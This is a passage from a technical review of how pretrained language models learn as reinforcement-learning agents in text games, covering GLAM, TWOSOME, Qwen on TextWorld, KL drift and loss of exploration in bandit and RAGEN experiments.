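The symbolic agent had easier input than the others. Carta and colleagues checked this with a very simple task, reaching a red ball in a room with no other objects. The symbolic agent learned it faster than DRRN, although each had about a million parameters and DRRN's reuse of old steps should have given it the advantage. Text slows learning for an agent that has to learn the language along with the task, but Flan-T5, which had already learned the language, still overtook the symbolic agent.

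However, Carta and colleagues calculated the success rates from completed episodes, and they note that easy tasks tend to be over-represented because they finish sooner. The effect appears to be large. In tests after training, Flan-T5 succeeded in 89% of episodes from the mixture, but in only about 20% of those that required picking up one object and then going to another. If all five types of task counted equally, even perfect scores on the other four would give an average of 84%, and the agent had also found no reliable way to unlock doors. The overall success rates therefore mostly reflect going to objects and picking them up. Every agent's curve has this bias, so it can't account for the whole gap between Flan-T5 and the other agents, though it may widen it.

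The largely random network may also have failed partly because its learning rate was too low. Carta and colleagues took their PPO settings from earlier work on text generation without tuning them, and the only learning rate they list is one millionth. A rate that low suits small adjustments to pretrained weights, but a large network with random weights usually needs a much higher one.

### Which part of the prior helps

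Flan-T5 learned quickly even though it did not start with a higher success rate than the other agents. Before training, it succeeded in 11% of episodes from the mixture, compared with 15% for an agent that chose commands at random. The confidence intervals overlap, so the model may have been no worse than chance, but there is no sign that it was better.

Carta and colleagues trained five versions of the 780-million-parameter network to go to a named object, with two runs per version. The versions differed in which weights came from pretraining and in how the network turned its calculations into command probabilities.

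| Pretrained weights | Source of command probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All | Pretrained output layer | Fastest learning and highest success |
| All except the output layer | New action heads | No better than the random networks for 250,000 steps, then a sudden improvement |
| Word embeddings only | New action heads | Slow learning |
| None | New action heads | Slow learning, much like the version above |
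| Word embeddings only | Random output layer covering the whole vocabulary | No learning in the time available |

Pretrained word embeddings alone made little difference. The second row is more surprising, because that network kept nearly everything Flan-T5 had learned and still had no advantage for 250,000 steps. Carta and colleagues suggest that the last layers of a language model arrange information for an output layer with about 32,000 tokens, and that six new action heads first have to learn to use this arrangement. The internal representations were useful, but the agent couldn't benefit from them quickly without their pretrained connection to the words of the commands.

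In this comparison, action scoring also works better than action heads for pretrained models, while action heads work better for randomly initialised ones. The first and last versions in the table are the cleanest pair because they differ only in whether the weights other than the embeddings came from pretraining, but the last version learned nothing. Carta and colleagues attribute this to the huge output layer, in which training involves fewer than a hundred tokens.

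Carta and colleagues also swapped the effects of "turn left" and "turn right" to test whether the prior has to be correct. Flan-T5 did worse than in the normal game at the very beginning, but its success rate then rose about as fast, so the incorrect prior was almost as useful as the correct one.

A model that already distinguishes left from right can easily swap the two directions, because it only has to connect each word to the other movement. A network without that distinction has to learn it first. The calculation with two commands leaves this out, since it treats each situation separately. BabyAI-Text has 18 combinations of colour and object, excluding doors, and the agent's view covers 36 tiles, which makes 648 combinations of target and position before counting any other object. If an update for a green ball on the left also changes what the agent does about a red key on the left,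 the agent doesn't have to learn each combination from its own rewards.

The initial action probabilities also helped, mainly by keeping the agent away from useless commands. Carta and colleagues gave the agents three, six or nine commands for the same task. Only turning left, turning right and going forward were useful, and the longest list added "sleep", "do nothing" and "think". Flan-T5 learned equally well with all three lists, while the other agents did worse as the list grew. After 50,000 steps, Flan-T5's lead over the next best agent was almost zero with three commands and 35 percentage points with nine.

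So Flan-T5's early lead came largely from not wasting attempts on useless actions such as "sleep". On Carta and colleagues' probe prompts, the untrained model already gave movement commands a higher probability when the goal was to reach something, but it could rate the wrong movement as much more likely than the right one. This helps to explain its poor score before training, since an agent that keeps turning the wrong way won't reach the ball, while one that acts at random may reach it by chance.

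The number of irrelevant objects had a smaller effect on Flan-T5 than on the symbolic agent. Carta and colleagues summarized each learning curve by its average height,

$$SE = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} SR_t,$$

where $SR_t$ is the success rate at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. This measure rewards both fast learning and a high final level, so it can't separate them. As the number of irrelevant objects rose from 4 to 16, performance fell by 14% for Flan-T5 and 38% for the symbolic agent. The largely random network didn't get worse, but only because it had learned almost nothing in any of the rooms.

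Model size had a large effect on learning. Carta and colleagues trained versions of Flan-T5 with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters for 400,000 steps. The smallest learned much more slowly than the 780-million-parameter version and reached a lower level of performance. They conclude that pretraining helps only when the network is large enough, and compare this to "emergent" abilities, which appear in large models but not in small ones. But three sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from steady improvement. The experiments on size, commands and irrelevant objects also had only two runs each, so small differences in their results mean little.

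### TWOSOME and a small PPO agent

Tan and colleagues compared TWOSOME with a PPO agent that had no language model. The PPO agent received the game state as numbers and used a tiny network, with 64 units in each of its first two layers. Unlike Carta and colleagues, they tried several learning rates for both methods and kept the best, which made the comparison fairer to the baseline.

With word normalization, TWOSOME learned the best policy for the tomato salad from 10,000 sampled steps and for the tomato and lettuce salad from 80,000. The PPO agent settled on a worse policy in the first task and took more than 500,000 steps to converge in the second. Tan and colleagues describe this as a failure to learn the optimal policy, but the trained PPO agent still delivered the right dish in every test episode of both tasks. Since the game penalizes time steps and wrong deliveries, the agent's lower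 return presumably came from detours or mistakes on the way.

In VirtualHome, the PPO agent learned nothing when it could choose from all the commands. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the number of commands, 10 in the pancake task and 17 in the television task. They then masked the commands irrelevant to the current situation, so that the agent couldn't choose them. The masked agent learned the best policy for the pancake task, but its success rate in the television task averaged only 33%, which is what one perfect run and two failures would give. TWOSOME reached 100% in both tasks. The masked PPO agent is the fairer comparison, because TWOSOME's command list in VirtualHome also left out commands that the agent couldn't use at the time.

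TWOSOME started much better than GLAM in three of the four tasks. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B succeeded in 36% of episodes in the tomato salad task, 81% in the pancake task and 45% in the television task. Tan and colleagues had worded the prompts to make useful commands more likely, so TWOSOME's advantage came from both the language model and the prompts. They didn't train a copy of LLaMA-7B from random weights for comparison, so their results don't show how much of the advantage came from pretraining.

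In the tomato and lettuce task, TWOSOME learned the best policy even though the untrained model never succeeded. Chopping a correct ingredient earned a reward, so the agent could learn without first making a complete salad by luck. Partial credit also made up for a starting success rate of zero in the repair tasks.

All these comparisons count steps in the game, which favours the language model because they leave out computation. Simulating a step in a kitchen takes almost no computation compared with the several runs of a seven-billion-parameter model needed to choose an action. Tan and colleagues count the extra time and cost of fine-tuning a language model as a serious weakness of their method. The small agent probably needed less computation to learn the three tasks it could solve. Needing fewer steps matters more where each attempt is slow or expensive, as with a physical robot.

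### Agents that score without reading

The small PPO agent received no text, and even agents that do may not need its meaning. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) trained DRRN on 12 Jericho games after removing the meaning from their text. In the hashed version, a function turned each description and command into a fixed list of random numbers. The same text always produced the same numbers, but changing a single word produced unrelated ones, so a person couldn't have played the game sensibly.

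The hashed agent finished with 25% of the maximum score on average, and the ordinary DRRN with 21%. The hashed agent did worse only in *Zork I*. About three points of its four-point lead come from a single game, *Pentari*, but it clearly did no worse overall without access to the meaning of the text.

A third agent saw the normal text of the commands but only the name of its location instead of the full description. Its final average was 12%, although the best scores it found during training were close to those of the others. It could find rewards but couldn't repeat the moves that led to them, because many different situations in a room looked the same. The agents needed the descriptions only to tell situations apart, and random numbers work as well as sentences for that.

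The set-up made memorization easy. Each agent played one game repeatedly for 100,000 steps, usually with the same random events each time, and received a list of valid commands. When Yao and colleagues changed the random events in every episode, the ordinary and hashed agents both averaged about 17%, though with only one run per game.

These agents were small networks without pretraining, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a language model's prior helps. It still affects how to interpret a comparison between a language model and DRRN. DRRN can learn what words mean, but the reward doesn't require it to, and doing so apparently helped it little in these games. If a language model beats DRRN, it may be the only one of the two that uses the meaning of the text.

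How much a game varies also matters. BabyAI-Text generates a new layout for every episode, so an agent would rarely see a memorized description again, and knowledge that applies to many layouts is valuable. In Overcooked and VirtualHome, Tan and colleagues trained a separate agent for each task, and an agent without language mastered three of the four tasks. In those three, the prior saved training steps but wasn't necessary for success.

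Meaning became useful when Yao and colleagues moved their agents from *Zork I* to the related *Zork III*. They kept the part of each network that processes text and retrained the rest for 10,000 steps. One agent had also been trained in *Zork I* to write out the command that came between two successive descriptions. It scored about 1 point out of 7, more than any agent trained on *Zork III* from scratch for 100,000 steps (about 0.4). The hashed agent, which represents text as random numbers, scored about 0.3. The ordinary DRRN scored even lower, so the text processing it had learned from reward in *Zork I* was less useful in *Zork III* than random numbers.

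### Starting models and supervised warm-up

In newer work, the agent often has to write its own commands rather than choose them from a list, so the prior also determines how often the game can execute them. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters this way on TextWorld. The easier games have two rooms, three objects and a four-step solution, and the harder ones have four rooms, six objects and an eight-step solution. The table gives success rates before training and after training with three algorithms.

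| Model and games | Before training | GRPO | RLOO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, easier | 15% | 18% | 51% | 88% |
| 1.5 billion, harder | 1% | 2% | 0% | 59% |
| 7 billion, easier | 65% | 79% | 97% | 98% |
| 7 billion, harder | 28% | 36% | 47% | 72% |

(For the smaller model on the easier games, Wang and Ammanabrolu also report 80% with PPO, when they limited episodes to 12 steps.)

The larger model started and finished higher in every column. A better start also made the choice of algorithm less important. On the easier games, the larger model scored almost the same with PPO and RLOO, while the smaller model's scores differed by 37 points. But a very low starting success rate doesn't rule out learning, since PPO raised the smaller model's rate from 1% to 59% on the harder games without any demonstrations.

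GRPO improved little in any row, and the chance of mixed groups explains only part of this. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight would rarely contain a success. At 65%, nearly every group would be mixed if all the games were equally difficult, yet GRPO gained only 14 points while PPO gained 33. The games probably varied in difficulty for the model, which would reduce the number of mixed groups. GRPO also assigns credit to individual moves less precisely. The results don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

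The starting success rate poorly predicts the final one when the games differ. Under PPO, the smaller model went from 7% to 68% in games with four times as many rooms as the easier games, but only from 8% to 54% in games with four times as many objects. What looks like a weak prior can also be partly due to a tight step limit. Before fine-tuning, the same model solved 5% of the easier games when allowed 6 steps and 17% when allowed 16. After fine-tuning, it solved 55% and 88% respectively.

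Researchers can also improve the starting policy by behavioural cloning on a few expert solutions before reinforcement learning begins. Wang and Ammanabrolu gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model solutions that TextWorld supplies with its games. They assumed one demonstration costs as much as ten episodes of reinforcement learning, to reflect the price of human work, and split a budget of 1,000 units between the two in different ways. All the training used the easier games.

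| Demonstrations | PPO episodes | Easier games: after cloning | Easier games: after PPO | Harder games: after cloning | Harder games: after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 54% | – | 11% |
| 20 | 800 | 59% | 62% | 15% | 15% |
| 40 | 600 | 75% | 72% | 51% | 44% |
| 60 | 400 | 71% | 85% | 53% | 59% |
| 80 | 200 | 94% | 95% | 29% | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 95% | – | 55% | – |

With 60 demonstrations and 400 episodes, the model reached 85%. Without demonstrations, it needed 5,000 episodes to reach 88%, which was far outside the budget. Training on demonstrations first can clearly replace a lot of trial and error. Cloning them raised the model from 17% to 71% before it received any reward, and PPO added the last 14 points. The demonstrations teach the model both how to phrase commands and which ones to choose, and the experiment doesn't show which of these saved more time.

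Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend the mixture of 60 demonstrations and 400 episodes and argue that reinforcement learning is essential for robustness, but their figures support this only weakly. Training on 100 demonstrations alone gave 95% on the easier games and 55% on the harder ones, compared with 85% and 59% for the recommended mixture. The four-point difference on the harder games isn't convincing, because the results from demonstrations alone go from 53% to 29% and back to 55% as the number of demonstrations rises. The best division would also change if demonstrations cost more or less than assumed.

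Warming up a model with behaviour cloning can do harm if the samples come from a different game. Wang and Ammanabrolu cloned behaviour from 3,553 ALFWorld samples and then trained the model on TextWorld with reinforcement learning. They also tried the reverse, and the policy quickly collapsed in both cases. They think habits from the first game conflicted with how the second one works.

In the experiment with left and right, Flan-T5 was choosing from six valid commands, so it could still try the right one, get the reward and soon recover from a prior that was exactly wrong. By contrast, a model that writes its own commands and has copied thousands of examples from another game may give almost all its probability to phrases that the new game doesn't accept. If so, it is like the agent that starts at 0.001 or lower, and it has to become less confident in those phrases before it can collect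 the rewards that would correct it.

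## How action probabilities move away from the prior

An agent can raise its success rate by correcting a few bad choices or by changing almost everything it does. Researchers have to compare the trained and starting policies in the same situations to find out which happened.

### Measuring drift

Recording command probabilities on fixed prompts, as in GLAM, identifies the commands that gained and lost, but only for the chosen prompts.

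KL divergence condenses the change in one situation into a single number. With $\pi_0$ for the starting policy and $\pi$ for the trained one, it is

$$D(\pi \| \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \ln \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the policies agree, and large if the trained policy favours a command that was very unlikely before training. If an agent has two commands and training raises the probability of the correct one from 50% to 90%, the divergence is 0.37. If the probability starts at 10% instead, the divergence is 1.76. Swapping the two policies in the formula changes 0.37 to 0.51, so a published figure is hard to interpret without knowing which order was used.

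The divergence for a whole episode is the sum of the divergences at each choice, averaged over the episodes the trained agent plays. For agents that write reasoning before they act, researchers can estimate the divergence by sampling text from the trained model and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability under that model and its probability under the prior.

Entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a|s) \ln \pi(a|s)$, ranges from 0 when the agent always picks the same command to 1.79 when it spreads its choices evenly over six. The formula doesn't include the starting policy, so entropy can stay the same even when the agent's preferences reverse. If an agent goes from 90% "turn left" and 10% "turn right" to the opposite, entropy is 0.33 both before and after, although the KL divergence between the two policies is 1.76. When entropy falls, the agent may have found the right command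 or may have stopped exploring too early.

### Eleven situations in BabyAI-Text

Each of GLAM's eleven fixed prompts describes one moment in a game and has one best command. The table summarizes what Carta and colleagues observed over about 1,170 updates.

| Goal | Situation | Best command | Flan-T5 during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the green ball | Ball straight ahead | go forward | Learned this in under 100 updates |
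| Go to the green ball | Ball to the left, after a wrong turn | turn left | Began with a strong wrong preference and corrected it in under 100 updates |
| Open the purple door | Purple key to the left | turn left | Did not learn that it needed the key |
| Open the purple door | Purple key directly ahead | pick up | Did not learn that it needed the key |
| Open the purple door | Key in hand, door directly ahead | toggle | Did not learn how key and door go together |
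| Pick up the green box | Box to the right | turn right | Gave useful commands high probability from the start |
| Pick up the green box | Box directly ahead | pick up | Learned this eventually, with some hesitation |
| Put the blue ball next to the red box | Ball in hand, box two steps ahead | drop | Still hesitated between this and "go forward" at the end |
| Pick up the blue ball then go to the red box | Ball to the left, box to the right | turn left | Learned this, after a period of near-equal odds for left and right |
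| Go to the red box after you pick up the blue ball | Same room | turn left | Ended up favouring the wrong direction |
| Pick up the green key then pick up the red box | Key in hand, box to the left | drop | Began to favour this more between updates 400 and 600 |

Before fine-tuning, the model favoured movement commands on the green-ball prompts and gave "pick up" a high probability on the green-box prompts. It could therefore already match kinds of command to kinds of task, and mostly had to learn from reward which of the plausible commands to use. For movement, it learned this within a hundred updates, or 128,000 steps, which is less than a tenth of the run.

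"Drop" took much longer to learn. It is useful mainly when the agent has to put one object next to another, and only after it has found and picked up the right object. The last prompt comes from a task that the agent never trained on, so any increase in the probability of "drop" there had to come from rewards in other tasks. Carta and colleagues note that the increase coincided with a change on the blue-ball prompt. They also write that the model began to ground "drop" after 800 updates, which doesn't quite fit the earlier dates, so the timing is approximate.

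Some of the agent's remaining uncertainty was about distance. In BabyAI-Text, an object described as "1 step forward" is directly in front of the agent, which can pick it up without moving, although in ordinary English the phrase could easily suggest taking a step first.

These curves are qualitative evidence, since each skill has only one to three prompts and an unusual feature of one room could affect the result.

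### "Then" and "after"

The "then" and "after" prompts differ only in the goal sentence. In both, the agent has to turn left to get the ball before it goes to the box on its right. With "after", the model wrongly came to favour turning right, towards the box, which the "after" sentence names first.

Carta and colleagues also tested complete episodes. With training, Flan-T5's success rate rose from 12% to 22% on tasks with "then" and from 13% to 17% on tasks with "after". They suggest that "then" is easier because the instruction names the actions in the order the agent must carry them out.

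The difference between 22% and 17% is weak evidence for this. The 99% confidence intervals are plus or minus 11 and 5 percentage points, and each is based on only two training runs. The formula for the intervals implies that the two runs scored about 18% and 26% with "then" and about 15% and 19% with "after", so the results overlap.

The mixture of training tasks may also explain the wrong turn. When the agent has to go to an object, pick one up, put one next to another or follow a "then" instruction, it should head first for the object that the instruction names first. This rule fails for "after" instructions and for locked doors, where the instruction names the door but the agent first needs the key. The agent may have learned the rule from the tasks where it worked and applied it to the others. Carta and colleagues didn't test this, but researchers could train a model mostly on "after"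 instructions and check whether it makes the error on "then" instructions instead.

### Why some wrong preferences lasted

A simple explanation is that reward corrects a wrong preference when the agent often tries the better command and often earns a reward after it. Flan-T5's quick recovery in the experiment with swapped turning commands fits this explanation well, since both commands had a high probability from the start and the agent therefore kept trying the right one.

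A wrong turn also adds about two steps, one to make it and one to undo it. With a limit of 64 steps, this lowers the reward for a success by only 0.028, so an agent that often turns the wrong way can still reach the ball and learn from the reward. The published curves for this experiment show success rates, so we can't tell from them whether the wrong preference disappeared in every situation.

The locked door is much harder because the agent must reach the key, pick it up, reach the door and toggle it before it receives any reward. If it completed each stage 30% of the time, it would open the door in 0.8% of attempts. If four of the 20 episodes in each update had doors, the agent would open one about once in 31 updates. With only one such stage, the same four episodes would produce more than one success per update on average.

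The door task also shows that frequently trying the right command isn't enough. Turning towards the key takes an ordinary movement command, and Flan-T5 used those all the time, but the agent rarely got a reward that depended on having fetched the key.

"After" instructions are harder to fit to the simple explanation. The model hesitated between directions, so it must have tried the right one fairly often, and some of its episodes succeeded. If the rule about the first-named object is the cause, rewards from the other tasks kept strengthening the wrong choice through the shared weights, and a better command has to earn enough reward to outweigh that effect.

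In a newer experiment, Wang and Ammanabrolu varied access to reward while keeping the starting model the same. They trained their Qwen3 model to repair software under different limits on tool calls, the commands it sends to the programming environment. Before training, its success rate was 3% or 4% under every limit. After training, it was still 3% with a limit of ten calls, but 18% with 25 and 22% with 40.

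This is consistent with the idea that reward must be within reach, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because the text length limit also rose from 3,000 to 6,000 tokens. A model with only ten calls may also be unable to finish a repair even if it has learned better habits.

### Where TWOSOME's choices changed

For each of their four tasks, Tan and colleagues show the sequence of commands that the trained agent uses. They also list the probabilities that LLaMA-7B gave to the available commands in the same situations before training. Comparing the two shows where training had to reverse the model's initial preference between commands. The table uses word-normalized probabilities, and its fourth column gives their product over the whole sequence.

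| Task | Commands in the learned sequence | Already the most likely command before training | Chance of the exact sequence before training | Success rate before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake | 6 | 4 | 1 in 350 | 81% |
| Television | 11 | 8 | 1 in 490,000 | 45% |
| Tomato salad | 6 | 3 | 1 in 950 | 36% |
| Tomato and lettuce salad | 10 | 3 | 1 in 70 million | 0% |

In 18 of the 33 situations, the trained agent uses the command that was already the most likely before training. The untrained model did much better than it would have if it had needed to produce one exact sequence of commands, because it could take detours and try again. In the pancake task, for instance, opening a microwave that is already open only wastes a step.

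Many of the reversals concern which action should come next. When the microwave was open and the agent was holding the pancake, "open the microwave" had a probability of 33.9% and "put the pancake in the microwave" 32.3%. When the television was on but the sofa was still out of reach, "take a seat on the sofa" had 28.5%, while "move to the sofa", which has to come first, had 21.2%. The gap was much wider at the end of the tomato salad task, where the agent, holding the finished salad, had a 40.8% probability of putting the bowl back on the cutting board and only 15.2% of serving it.

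In all 15 situations where the preferred command changed, the better command started with a probability of at least 7%. An agent would therefore try it at least once in about 14 visits on average, which again fits the simple explanation.

The agents without normalization are a harder test. In the tomato and lettuce task, they started with a 0.11% probability of choosing the command to put the tomato on the first cutting board, and 0.13% for putting the lettuce on the second. All three runs still reached 100% success, so an agent can learn the task even if it rarely tries the right command at the beginning.

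Penalties for a common mistake may have helped raise the probability of the right command. When the agent holds the raw lettuce, "serve the dish" has a probability of 85.7%. If penalties push that close to zero and the other commands keep their relative probabilities, the right command becomes seven times as likely, rising from 0.13% to 0.9%, even if the agent has never tried it. Once the agent does try it, it soon earns a reward for chopping the lettuce.

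Repeated mistakes can also teach an agent to avoid a situation, as with the raw tomato. Tan and colleagues see the same risk in the pancake task without normalization, where the agent still gave "open the microwave" a probability of 79% when the microwave was already open. However, every run eventually learned to finish this task.

The learned sequences show which commands the trained agent chooses but not how strongly it prefers them. As a rough estimate, an agent would need an average probability of about 98% per command to complete the six-command tomato salad sequence without a detour in 90% of episodes. The probability of "serve the dish" would have to rise from 15% to roughly that level.

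The scoring rule also affects how much the language model's probabilities must change to produce a given change in the policy. With word normalization, no command can score above 1, so for "put the pancake in the microwave" to reach 95% in the policy, the scores of the six other commands must add up to no more than 0.053. "Open the microwave" has three words, so its probability as ordinary text must fall from 12.4% before training to at most 0.053 cubed, or about 0.015%. Without normalization, only the ratio between the phrases' probabilities matters, and "open the microwave" could keep a probability of several percent if the pancake command became likely enough.

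### What a KL penalty would change

A training method can discourage drift by subtracting the KL divergence from the reward. For a single choice with rewards $r(a)$, it then looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to one, which adds a constant $\mu$ to the condition for the maximum:

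$$r(a) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \beta - \mu = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\, e^{r(b)/\beta}}.$$

The best policy is proportional to the prior multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. In a game with many steps, the expected return after the command, minus later penalties, replaces $r$.

Suppose the better of two commands earns 1 more reward than the other but has a prior probability of only 0.1. Its starting odds are 1 to 9, and the difference in reward multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is about 7.4 and the better command ends up with a probability of 45%, so the agent would still choose the worse command more often, even after unlimited training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and the better command's probability is over 99.9%.

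If the prior is 0.001, the better command has a probability of 0.7% with $\beta = 0.5$ and 96% with $\beta = 0.1$. A low prior only delays learning when there is no penalty, as in the earlier calculation of learning time, but with a penalty it also changes which policy maximises the training objective.

A penalty preserves wrong preferences most strongly where mistakes reduce the reward only slightly. In the example with a 64-step limit, a wrong turn reduces the reward by 0.028. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a prior of 0.1 on the right turn, the best policy would choose the right turn only 13% of the time. But the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Carta and colleagues multiply rewards by 20 during training, which raises the reduction to 0.56. With the same $\beta$, the best policy would then choose the right turn 97% of the time.

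The PPO settings published for GLAM include no coefficient for a KL penalty. They include an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01, but this doesn't pull the policy towards the prior. Incomplete learning is therefore a better explanation for Flan-T5's remaining mistakes with doors and "after" than a KL penalty that outweighed the reward for correcting them.

TWOSOME had no such penalty either, although Tan and colleagues list a KL target of 0.02. In PPO, such a target normally limits how far each update moves the policy from the previous one. With two commands, a divergence of 0.02 is enough to raise the probability of one from 50% to 60%, and the next update can start from 60%. The tomato salad agent found the best policy after about 80 updates, enough for many small changes to add up.

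### A minimum for newer agents

Success rates can give a lower limit for drift even without any recorded action probabilities. If an agent succeeds in a share $q$ of episodes before training and $p$ afterwards, the KL divergence between its episodes after and before training is at least

$$p \ln \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This holds if both policies face the same mixture of games, because sorting episodes into successes and failures can hide differences between the policies but can't create any.

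In Wang and Ammanabrolu's 2025 experiments, PPO raised the success rate of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the harder TextWorld games from 1% to 59%. That increase requires a divergence from the prior of at least about 2.0 per episode, though because the 1% is rounded, the minimum could be between 1.8 and 2.5. The seven-billion-parameter model went from 28% to 72% on the same games, which requires at least 0.42. GLAM's Flan-T5 rose from 11% to 89% on a different mixture of tasks, which requires at least 1.6.

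A divergence of 2.0 means the trained model's episodes are typically between seven and eight times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. The larger model could improve with less drift because it already won more often before training. These figures don't show that it drifted less, since training may have changed its policy far more than necessary.

If all the games are equally hard, an agent can stay at the minimum by making all winning episodes more likely by one factor and all losing episodes less likely by another. A KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ leads to the same result when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, so a model that starts with a 1% success rate would reach 7% with $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.6% with $\beta = 0.1$.

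Actual training can also change the wording of the reasoning, the length of the answers or the route through the game. If researchers sampled episodes from the smaller Qwen model and measured a divergence of 20, most of it would come from changes like these, which weren't necessary for winning 59% of its games.

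## Loss of exploration and of varied reasoning during training

In online reinforcement learning, an agent gets no further evidence about a command once it stops trying it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that exploration comes mainly from randomly sampling tokens, which researchers adjust through the temperature and entropy bonuses. As training makes a few tokens much more probable than the rest, the agent explores less.

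### How training on one's own choices narrows them

Training on reward can even make the best command less likely for a while. The invented example below has one situation and three commands. Plain policy gradient changes each command's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage, because the agent learns more from commands it tries more often.

| Command | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Change in score |
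|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60% | 0.22 | +0.132 |
| B | 1 | 2% | 0.62 | +0.012 |
| C | 0 | 38% | −0.38 | −0.144 |

Under a softmax, a command's probability rises only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average change in scores, which is about 0.025 here. B's score rises by less than that, so B becomes less likely even though it is the best command.

With exact gradients, training would eventually favour B. Once C has almost disappeared, the average reward is close to 0.6, so A has almost no advantage, while B still has one of about 0.4. But an agent that learns from samples has to try B to discover that advantage. If it chooses B with a probability of 2%, then in 67% of batches with 20 visits to the situation, it never tries B.

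### Greedy choices in bandit games

Exploration also matters within a single game, where an agent can use the record of its earlier moves in the prompt. Researchers study this with multi-armed bandits, games in which the player repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, without knowing their average payoffs. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on text-based bandits, such as a room with coloured buttons. In each of a game's 50 rounds, the model reads its past choices and rewards, writes out its reasoning and picks a button.

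They compared the models with upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard bandit algorithm. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff so far, with a larger bonus for arms it has tried less often, and picks the arm with the highest total.

Greediness is a strong preference for the best arm among the few tried so far. With ten arms, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average, and the two larger models tried 65%. After about ten steps, they hardly tried anything new. Without written reasoning, each model tried only about 25% of the arms.

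Frequency bias is a preference for whichever action occurs most often in the prompt, even if it earned little reward. Schmied and colleagues measured it by repeating one action up to 100 times in the history. The smallest model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, while the largest did so only 14% of the time but was greedy instead. Schmied and colleagues suspect that frequency bias comes from supervised pretraining, since models trained to copy recorded actions show a similar bias.

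The knowing-doing gap is the difference between working out the right action and taking it. Schmied and colleagues told the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the value of each arm and act on the result. Its calculations identified the correct arm 87% of the time. Yet even after a correct calculation, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best arm among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.)

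They then fine-tuned the two smaller models with PPO on reasoning that the models had generated themselves. Both models' regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm, fell. The share of arms that the smallest model tried was lower after 10,000 updates than before training, but 12 percentage points higher after 30,000. When the history contained at most ten repetitions, this model chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%. Its bias toward that action remained strong when there were many repetitions.

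Reinforcement learning made this agent explore more within a game. This doesn't contradict the example with three commands, because here exploring itself led to reward. An agent that finds a better arm early in a bandit game gets higher rewards for the rest of the 50 steps.

Schmied and colleagues also conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their main evidence is indirect. They measured the gap in the largest model, which they didn't fine-tune. The smaller models' lower regret after fine-tuning could come from better reasoning as easily as from following their reasoning more faithfully.

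Adding exploration methods had mixed effects. The most effective was making the agent try every arm once at the start, which brought even the untrained 27-billion-parameter model close to UCB. That model could evidently use information about the arms, and its main weakness was collecting it. Giving a reward bonus of 1 for trying a new arm during training raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70% and lowered regret further.

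Written reasoning was important for learning. Without it, the smallest model after fine-tuning barely matched its own performance with reasoning before fine-tuning. Doubling its output limit from 256 to 512 tokens raised its performance to that of the fine-tuned nine-billion-parameter model. Behavioural cloning of UCB's choices also worked very well, with or without reasoning, so the small model could follow a good exploration strategy that it hadn't found through reward.

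The smallest model improved at tic-tac-toe too. Its average return rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against an opponent that moved at random, and from −0.95 to 0, the value of a draw, against a strong search program. It needed a list of the legal moves in its prompt to play this well.

### The Echo Trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, found a more damaging loss of variety. They trained Qwen2.5 models to reason and act in four environments, using the model with half a billion parameters for the first three and the model with three billion for the last:

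- In a bandit with two arms, one arm always pays 0.15, and the other pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. The arms have suggestive names such as Phoenix and Dragon.
- In Sokoban, the agent pushes a box to a target. It can't pull the box back, so one wrong push can ruin the puzzle.
- In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes. Each move goes in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise sideways.
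- In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches a request.

In the bandit, luck can easily mislead the agent. The risky arm has the higher average payoff, 0.25, but an agent that tries it four times has a 32% chance of getting nothing. Training on that batch would make the agent less likely to choose the better arm.

Both PPO and GRPO worked in WebShop. In the bandit and Sokoban, performance improved and then collapsed with both algorithms, but the collapse came later with PPO. In Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable than PPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that random slipping makes it hard for PPO's value head to predict returns.

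They call the collapse an Echo Trap. Early in training, the bandit agent wrote varied guesses about what the names might imply. By step 150, it wrote nearly identical sentences about choosing Dragon, without giving a reason. They attribute this to the agent repeatedly training on its own rewarded phrases, which makes those phrases more common in the next batch.

Repetitive text isn't always a fault. If Dragon is the better arm in every game, an agent has little need for new arguments. The later fall in rewards and instability in training are stronger evidence of a problem.

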